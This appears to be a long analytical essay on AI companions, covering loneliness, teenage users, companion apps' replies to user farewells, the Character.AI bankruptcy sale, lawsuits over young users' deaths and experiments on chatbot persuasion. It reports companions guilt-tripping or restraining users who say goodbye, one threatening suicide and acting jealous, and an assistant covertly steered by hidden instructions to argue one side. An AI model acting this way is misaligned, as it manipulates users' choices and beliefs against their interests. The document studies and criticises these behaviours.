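A companion could relieve loneliness every time a person uses it and still leave them lonelier after a year. Suppose each chat lowers someone's loneliness by 7 points for an evening, but the chats also lead them to see their friends a little less, which raises their usual level of loneliness by 1 point a month. After a year their usual level is 12 points higher, but each chat still lowers it by 7 points for the evening. An experimenter who compared their feelings before and after each chat would find a benefit every time. The user would notice this benefit too, which would give them a good reason to start the next chat and make the slower change hard to notice.

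The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for parts of this process. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support the drop after each chat, and feeling listened to seems to explain much of it. The slower change might begin with a shift in how human company feels by comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none, for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

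But they didn't spend less time with other people. Three weeks may have been too short to show whether flattery drives people apart, or the loss of satisfaction may be too small to change what they do. None of these studies has followed the same people all the way from relief to dissatisfaction to fewer friends.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Just over half chose the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A defender can fairly say that people knew what they liked, but they couldn't know from a short conversation how they would feel about their friends three weeks later.

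Some users have little human company to give up, so chatbot conversations may never gradually replace it. A student could lose much more than they do if the same conversations take the place of friendships he would have made in his first term. Users' ratings of the chatbot can't measure that difference.

### Teenagers and people in crisis

Most of these trials used paid adults from online panels, who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day under supervision, so the results are a poor guide to the users people worry about most. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Kirk and colleagues recruited nobody under 18. Their participants also had set sessions, a button for reporting harm and a thorough debriefing at the end. They did not test what happens when someone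 talks to a companion until four in the morning, night after night.

Nguyen and colleagues summarise a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14. She alleges that he had become deeply attached to one of the company's characters, withdrawn from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. If this is accurate, his attachment was far more serious than a change of a few points on a sadness scale. A lawsuit can't establish how often this happens, or what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

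A general-population trial is too small to detect rare harm. Suppose a warm companion brought on a crisis in one user in 10,000. Kirk and colleagues gave about 800 people one of the two warm versions, so the chance of seeing a single case would have been about 8%. Among ten million users, the same risk would mean a thousand crises. Warmth could therefore seriously harm a small minority even though the trial found that it made no difference to average mental health.

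Larger trials would help with adults, but researchers can't ethically give a suicidal teenager a chatbot that they suspect of making things worse. They could instead take companions away from some existing users, as Zhao and colleagues did with general-purpose AI, or make the companions less warm and compare the results. Some young users were distressed when Character.AI restricted their access, so even these studies would have risks.

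## How companies use and control the attachment

Companies often gain from keeping people talking, unlike the researchers who ran the trials of dependence. Their interests conflict with the user's most plainly when the user wants to end a conversation or stop using the companion altogether. The company can also change or withdraw the companion without the user's agreement.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

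*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot, instead of just closing the app, in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, and the software still has time to reply.

Researchers audited six popular companion apps by having the language model GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app and classified the companion's reply to the farewell. GPT-4o wrote all the farewells, although the paper's abstract describes them as real.

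PolyBuzz used at least one tactic to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The researchers found no such reply in 200 attempts on the sixth app, Flourish, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a social aim as well as profit. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no paid extras at the time. This fits the view that design and ownership decide the outcome, though one app isn't enough to tell which features made the difference. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and had the two highest rates and the lowest among the other five apps.

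Two of the researchers classified the replies, and their list of tactics is broad. The most common tactic, found in about a third of the replies they counted, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A human host who says "Leaving already?" is usually just being polite. The 13% of replies in which the companion role-played restraining the user in some way are harder to excuse.

### Another minute and a half

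De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

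| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people then stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| A hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
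| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Hurt at being left ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. After the hook, people sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The difference in messages is apparently the basis for the abstract's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times.

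Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five tactics, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. When one participant's chatbot asked whether it mattered to them at all, the participant assured it that it had been "more than enough". Staying without enjoyment resembles, on a very small scale, the wanting without liking that Kirk and colleagues described.

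In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues with 1,160 people, messages meant to keep people from leaving worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so such messages evidently don't require a strong attachment. A plea not to leave might have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but the researchers didn't test that.

People were much more inclined to give up an app whose companion begged or restrained them, so defenders of free choice may be right that customers will leave over the cruder tactics. But the hook kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested its replies for both engagement and cancellations would have good reason to keep the hook.

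### Leaving a companion for good

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* studied 16 people from seven countries whose romantic relationships with AI companions had begun in early adulthood. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers didn't have to rely entirely on participants' memories.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her that it had missed her. A man who had resolved to leave an app called Kindroid went back because he liked how lifelike its companions were, with faces that moved as they talked.

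Another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive and told her what not to wear to a party. It said it would kill itself if she left. She left anyway, but the threat frightened her so much that she didn't want to try another companion. A second Character.AI user started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion reacted jealously when she mentioned him. When she travelled to see him, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. She was still in the relationship with the companion when the researchers interviewed her.

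General-purpose chatbots can behave in similar ways. A student told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It answered that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Muldoon and Parke think the company behind ChatGPT has different incentives, but this exchange suggests that the behaviour can still appear.

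Six of the sixteen relationships had ended, so leaving was possible. The interviews can't show how common the worst experiences are. The researchers approached some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships, and someone whose companion had threatened suicide probably has more reason to post than someone who quietly lost interest.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) looked for similar experiences among teenagers. They started with 895,600 Reddit posts, used a language model to identify posters who were probably aged 13 to 17, and analysed quotations from 3,930 posts. These posters described comfort and practice for relationships, but also emotional dependence and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives. They felt guilt, obligation and grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. This weakens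 the argument that informed users have little to fear, at least for young users.

The study does not reliably show how many teenagers have these problems. Its search gave extra weight to posts that combined terms for attachment with terms for distress, so it was bound to find unhappy users. The study also relied on the language model to infer users' ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams.

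### Whether companies intend it

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the ritual of saying goodbye, but their audit measured what apps produced in a test, which can't establish what the companies intended. The interviews and Reddit posts record what people experienced, so they can't establish intent either.

Some of the replies have innocent explanations besides the jealous lovers in the models' training text. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide and modelled it on a book character with a mental illness, so the software may simply have been playing that character.

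Better evidence of intent would be an instruction in the hidden persona to prolong conversations, or an internal test in which a company compared farewells and chose the one that kept people in the conversation longest. Muldoon and Parke described voice messages that users had to pay to hear. These come closer to showing intent than any clingy reply does, because a model can become clingy during training without anyone planning it, but someone has to build a payment screen.

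However, no company can claim ignorance for long, because any company can repeat the audit on its own app within days. Flourish's results suggest that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic roleplay from the app. Users still had a companion with the same name, but it now rejected advances it had previously accepted. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief. Reuters reported in March that Luka had restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

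In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then gave it back to paying users within days when they protested. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, and Brandie grieved over this second withdrawal.

Luka and OpenAI did not need their users' consent. Protest worked for a while, but only because the companies chose to give way, so users were still under the kind of domination that worries relational theorists.

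A company may also have good reasons to use this power. GPT-4o's flattery was arguably such a reason. Character.AI used the same power when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing these as "extraordinary steps" that it believed were right. Many of its critics wished it had taken them sooner. In all these cases, users have no say in the decision and no way to keep what they valued when it goes against them.

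### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also lose control of its companions if it runs out of money. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending itself against lawsuits and investigations, Faisal reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

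Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, including code for training and safety. The licence did not include the companions, users' data or the finished models.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for Character.AI's platform, including its models, accounts and chat histories. The company was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required disclosure.

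Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale would include location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. Oregon's attorney general added that the buyer wouldn't have to delete people's data on request (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). The coalition argued that state law forbade the sale, and California's attorney general said that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their data.

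At the states' request, the court ordered the appointment of an independent consumer privacy ombudsman to review how a sale would affect customers' information, according to Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with $24.7 million in cash. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million because it also counts non-cash items. The cash comes to little more than a dollar for each of the 21 million accounts, and that price includes the app and its models. Disney won its licence for $20 million. In early December the court had not yet approved either sale and planned a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

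Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, users will keep their characters and chat histories, and no under-18 accounts will transfer. Excluding those accounts would be a substantial concession to the states and would leave about 19 million US accounts in the sale. Some of those may belong to teenagers who gave a false age when they registered.

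A sale is probably better than a closure for a user who wants to keep a companion. It is worse for someone who wants to leave and be forgotten, because deleting an app doesn't take back what they confided to it. A user who trusted Character.AI enough to describe an eating disorder never decided to trust Octave Advisors. The new owner would also control how the companions behave, and could make them less clingy or use what each person had confided to make them more persuasive.

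### Lawsuits over young users' deaths

In the best-known case against Character.AI, Sewell Setzer III's mother sued over his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused his death.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI settled several lawsuits that year which accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but also because a trial would be expensive and keep a child's death in the news, so the settlements don't show whether Character.AI was at fault.

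Makers of general-purpose chatbots face similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot had in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of suits is a better measure of political concern than of the strength of the evidence.

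Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, where proof of intent is most likely to be found. If a case settles, the public often never sees those documents. The Character.AI sale may make accountability even harder, because the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Families with claims would then normally have to seek compensation from what remains of the old company, not from the chatbots' new owner.

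## Does closeness make a chatbot more persuasive?

A company that controls an AI companion could use it to change what users believe or buy. Critics fear that attached users would be easy to influence because they no longer question what the companion tells them. Several large experiments support the claim that chatbots are good at persuading people, but researchers have barely tested whether a user's bond with a chatbot makes it more persuasive.

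If chatbots persuade strangers as easily as they persuade users who feel close to them, the risk is not limited to AI companions, and keeping people away from them would do little to reduce it.

### Debating champions against a chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

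In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared their change in rating with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win a £1,000 prize. The AI still changed people's opinions more than any of the human groups did.

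| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved too little to rule out chance.

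In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People might be harder to persuade if the donation were £50 a month.

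Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

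All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need a bond to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead over human strangers may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. A friend or family doctor might still do better.

### Why information seems to matter most

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers tested a version of the AI limited to roughly human speed and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

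Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's speed and length helped because they let it deliver more information. It normally made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims tended to persuade more. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense of being understood by only about 7.

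The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported figures imply that the coached debaters made between four and five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. The researchers also can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last would be the most worrying for autonomy, because the length of a list is a poor reason to believe its contents.

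Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, approached the question by removing possible causes one at a time. Their two experiments involved 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, an ordinary conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered people's belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then varied the conversation:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
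|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| AI has to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI has to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI had no evidence to offer, was clearly weaker. The AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but achieved about a third of the usual effect. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief lowered it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. These comparisons could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so a friendly manner might still have contributed a few points.

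The result for short replies seems to conflict with the debating experiments, in which restricting the AI made it less persuasive. The amount of information lost may explain the difference. Costello and colleagues halved the length of the conversation, but the number of factual claims fell by only a third, from about 26 to 18, while the debating AI lost two thirds of its claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that information matters. In its experiment with 304 people, beliefs changed most after detailed answers in a moderately confident tone.

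### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about one subject. Erickson's "fake friend", by contrast, is an assistant that people use for their own purposes while it quietly serves someone else's. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to testing this situation.

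Researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

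Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of covert argument amounted to about 1 percentage point and that of the open conversation to about 21. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

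The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked the topic because it is relevant to work, money and the effects of AI. After five weeks it had reached a third of the people assigned to it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant, and by the end it had reached 60% of them.

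One can estimate the effect on the people it reached by assuming that the covert instructions had no effect on the other 40%. The average for the whole group was 0.034, so the average for those it reached was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues calculate a slightly higher figure, 0.068, because they divide by 51 percentage points instead of 60. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the assigned side of the argument by 51 points. On either figure, people who encountered the covert argument moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

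Lack of opportunity therefore explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this. People whose earlier conversations suggested that the subject would come up most often had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those for whom it was expected to come up least, but their views shifted no further.

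People with the covert version were somewhat more likely to say the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that used a covert version might therefore lose customers, though these differences were small (about 0.12 standard deviations).

The experiment offers only weak evidence that trust makes an assistant more persuasive. The covert arguments moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant was also not a companion. Participants had used it for a month, and the researchers paid them to do so. Nothing in the design encouraged them to think of it as a friend, the way Brandie thought of Daniel.

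### From one conversation to a whole population

The effect on a population depends on how many people a persuasive conversation reaches as well as how far it moves them. Suppose that an openly persuasive conversation shifts support for a policy by 21 percentage points but reaches only 5% of adults, roughly the share who regularly use a chatbot for companionship. Support in the whole population then moves by:

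0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 percentage point

This assumes that every companion pushes in the same direction, that users respond like the participants in the experiment and that nobody argues back. If the effect faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 0.15 points would remain after ten months, so a company that wanted to influence an election would do better to wait until the final week.

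A one-point shift could decide a close vote, but most votes aren't that close. The covert experiment also estimated an effect of about one point among the people assigned to it, a small effect that Velez and colleagues compare to that of campaign advertisements. But these calculations concern collective outcomes, and a user whose companion has misled her about a policy has lost some control over her own beliefs even if the policy passes by a wide margin.

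### Warmth in a single conversation

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether warmth and personal references make an AI assistant more persuasive. The 407 British participants read about a flood barrier planned by Harborview, a city invented so that none of them would already have an opinion about the project. They read that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks.

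Every participant's assistant had the same arguments, but the researchers randomly varied how it presented them. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. The personal version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Other participants had a version that was both warm and personal, or a plain one that was neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth on its own made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a scale from 0 to 100, and personal references on their own had almost the same effect. The version with both was nearly as persuasive as the plain one. Mentioning someone's hobby may seem friendly from a warm assistant but odd from a formal one, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

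None of this detectably changed what people decided. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it. That is a lot of deference to an unfamiliar machine over experts after a single conversation.

The researchers also asked participants about two kinds of trust. People who thought the assistant was competent tended to move further from the experts, while those who trusted it emotionally tended to move less. This is the opposite of what critics of companions would expect. But participants answered these questions after making their decision, so the decision may have influenced their answers.

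The experiment is a good test of a friendly style, but it provides much weaker evidence about the effects of friendship. Most people finished the study in about 12 minutes, and they had no stake in Harborview's budget. They rated even the plain assistant as fairly warm, so the researchers compared a friendly assistant with a gushing one. A user who has confided in the same companion for a year may respond quite differently to its advice.

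Other experiments on friendliness have had mixed results. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that in spoken conversations, flattery made people feel more in agreement with an AI arguing for one side, but didn't make them think the AI was more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had each participant talk with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the participant and the other agent. Participants' attitudes changed most when the conversation began with an icebreaker and the second agent was then persuaded. Some of that influence came from seeing the other agent be persuaded, which can't happen when a user talks to a single companion.

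### A week with a stranger

Romance scammers spend weeks building affection before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could do that work. For seven days, volunteers messaged a human stranger and an AI posing as one. Both tried to build a platonic friendship, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

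The 22 people who completed the trial trusted the AI more than the human, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One said the AI was such pleasant company that it was "almost addictive". When it asked them to install the app, 46% (about ten people) did so, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and people may have found one more useful than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part as part of their job, so they may not have been very committed to the friendships. Another ten volunteers had dropped out before the end.

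The trial also compared an AI with a human, so it didn't test whether the week of friendship made the AI more persuasive. That would have required a group in which the AI asked for the same favour on the first day. AI strangers did well in the debating experiments, so some of those ten people might have installed the app on the first day too.

Unlike most companion users, the participants also thought their friend was human, so the trial is better evidence about fraud than about companions. Fraudsters already use these tools. From late 2024 onwards, the same team interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building.

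### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Advice gives a companion more chances to influence its user than politics does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot about their relationships. Some participants used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had information from a questionnaire about them, and the rest used one that had no information about them.

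Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to follow its advice, whichever version they had. The personalised versions didn't make people feel closer, and after the first session people were less inclined to take advice from them. People may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got acquainted with it.

Over the five days in which people grew closer to the chatbot and more willing to follow its advice, they also came to see it as more competent and more useful. Those are good reasons to listen to it, so closeness may not be why they became more willing. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

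The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence of cause. Warmth increased reliance on the chatbot by 2.71 points out of 100. The reliance measure combines acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so people may not have followed its advice any more often. The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher than those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month.

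This is the closest thing to experimental evidence that a bond gives a chatbot more influence over its user. The effect is small, comes from a mixed measure, and relies on self-reports.

Among people who use companions, Nguyen and colleagues identified "parasocial trust", in which users come to treat a companion's judgements and advice as reliable. In their transcripts it coincided with signs of relational harm 21 times, and 11 of those involved dependency. But users may trust a companion because they depend on it, or depend on it because its advice has been good. The transcripts also can't show whether the same advice would have been less convincing from a stranger.

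Knowing a chatbot for a long time may not teach people when to distrust it unless they find out whether its advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an adviser that had always been right in 67% of cases and one that had always been wrong in 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time, no less often than the one that had always been right.

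Trust in the AI tended to be high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Companion users may rarely see such evidence. Someone who asks whether to confront her sister, and then does, never learns what would have happened if she hadn't. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success in these conversations, but the researchers didn't assign advisers to flatter some people and not others, so it may not have caused the success.

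### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments compared a person's long-standing companion with an unfamiliar chatbot making the same case to a similar person. Researchers could come close by giving people warm or cold chatbots for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then testing an identical argument about, say, pensions. Half of each group would hear it from the chatbot they knew and half from a new one with the same manner. If the familiar chatbot's advantage over the new one were larger in the warm group, attachment would be a likely reason. Testing this on existing companion users would be more realistic but harder to justify, because the researchers would be using a chatbot someone considers a friend to influence their political views.

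A bond could give a companion more influence by creating more opportunities to persuade, even if it added nothing to the force of an argument. The covert assistant struggled because basic income seldom came up. Companion users often talk for hours a week, and many presumably mention money worries and opinions of the government. A user who notices that a companion has become biased may also be more reluctant to give it up than someone paid to try an assistant.

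A companion can also influence people without making an argument. One user began referring to her boyfriend differently because her companion acted jealous, although it had given her no facts about him. She did so out of concern for the companion's feelings, so an unfamiliar chatbot would probably have influenced her much less. Experiments on policy opinions can't detect this kind of influence, but it may be the most important way closeness gives a companion power over its user.

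### Whether accurate facts threaten autonomy

If a chatbot changes someone's mind with accurate, relevant facts, they don't seem to have lost anything. A man who gives up a conspiracy theory because the evidence is against it has used his judgement, and he can still reject the argument. He would probably endorse the influence if he saw how it worked. Costello and colleagues found that warning people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably reduce its effect, which is some evidence for this.

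However, the same method also works with falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone may be glad that facts changed their mind without realising that some of those facts were wrong.

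Even accurate facts can mislead if someone has selected them to support one side. The covert assistant argued for basic income to people who opposed it and against it to people who supported it, and every sentence could have been true in both cases. A company that gave its assistant such instructions would want to change people's minds whether or not they had good reason to change them, and Klenk would probably call that manipulation. Barristers also present one side, but a jury knows whom they represent and hears from the other side as well. Users of a covertly persuasive assistant don't know it is arguing for a side, and nobody presents the other side to them.

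Speed could be another problem. The AI in the debating experiments made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, and few people could check them that fast. Listeners might give way simply because they can't keep up. If so, the effect would probably fade quickly once they had time to think, but it lasted at least as well as the effect of the slower human persuaders. This suggests that people weren't just overwhelmed, although it doesn't mean that they had checked the claims.

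A chatbot may not need to aim at persuasion to correct false beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about as much as when it was told to persuade. A companion could therefore tell its user that a rumour is false without trying to change her mind, and she could reasonably welcome that from a friend or a stranger.

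## What a cloned voice does to the listener's judgement

A fraudster with a voice clone exploits trust that the real speaker has earned, often over decades, whereas an AI companion has to earn its user's trust itself. A mother who thinks she hears her daughter crying for help isn't considering whether the caller is likeable, so the fraudster doesn't need good arguments or a pleasant manner.

The listener may then reason quite well from a false premise. Deborah Del Mastro paid $5,400 to people she believed were holding her daughter. The decision reflected what she cared about most, and it would have been defensible if the kidnapping had been real. She was wrong about one fact, and she recovered her judgement as soon as she learned that her daughter was safe, though the money was gone by then. An attachment to a companion can gradually change what a person wants, so learning one fact may not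 undo it.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explained in "The Right to Lie" (1986) that deception rules out consent because people can't agree to what is happening to them if they don't know what it is. Del Mastro believed she was agreeing to ransom her daughter, so she did not consent to giving $5,400 to a stranger whose story was false.

### Five hours on the telephone

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Del Mastro received from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard a panicked voice that she took to be her daughter's, saying that she loved her mother and was sorry and scared, before it cut out.

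The man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house at once. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired money to Mexico from several places. Finally she went to a grocery store where she expected to find her daughter. When she couldn't find her, she phoned and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

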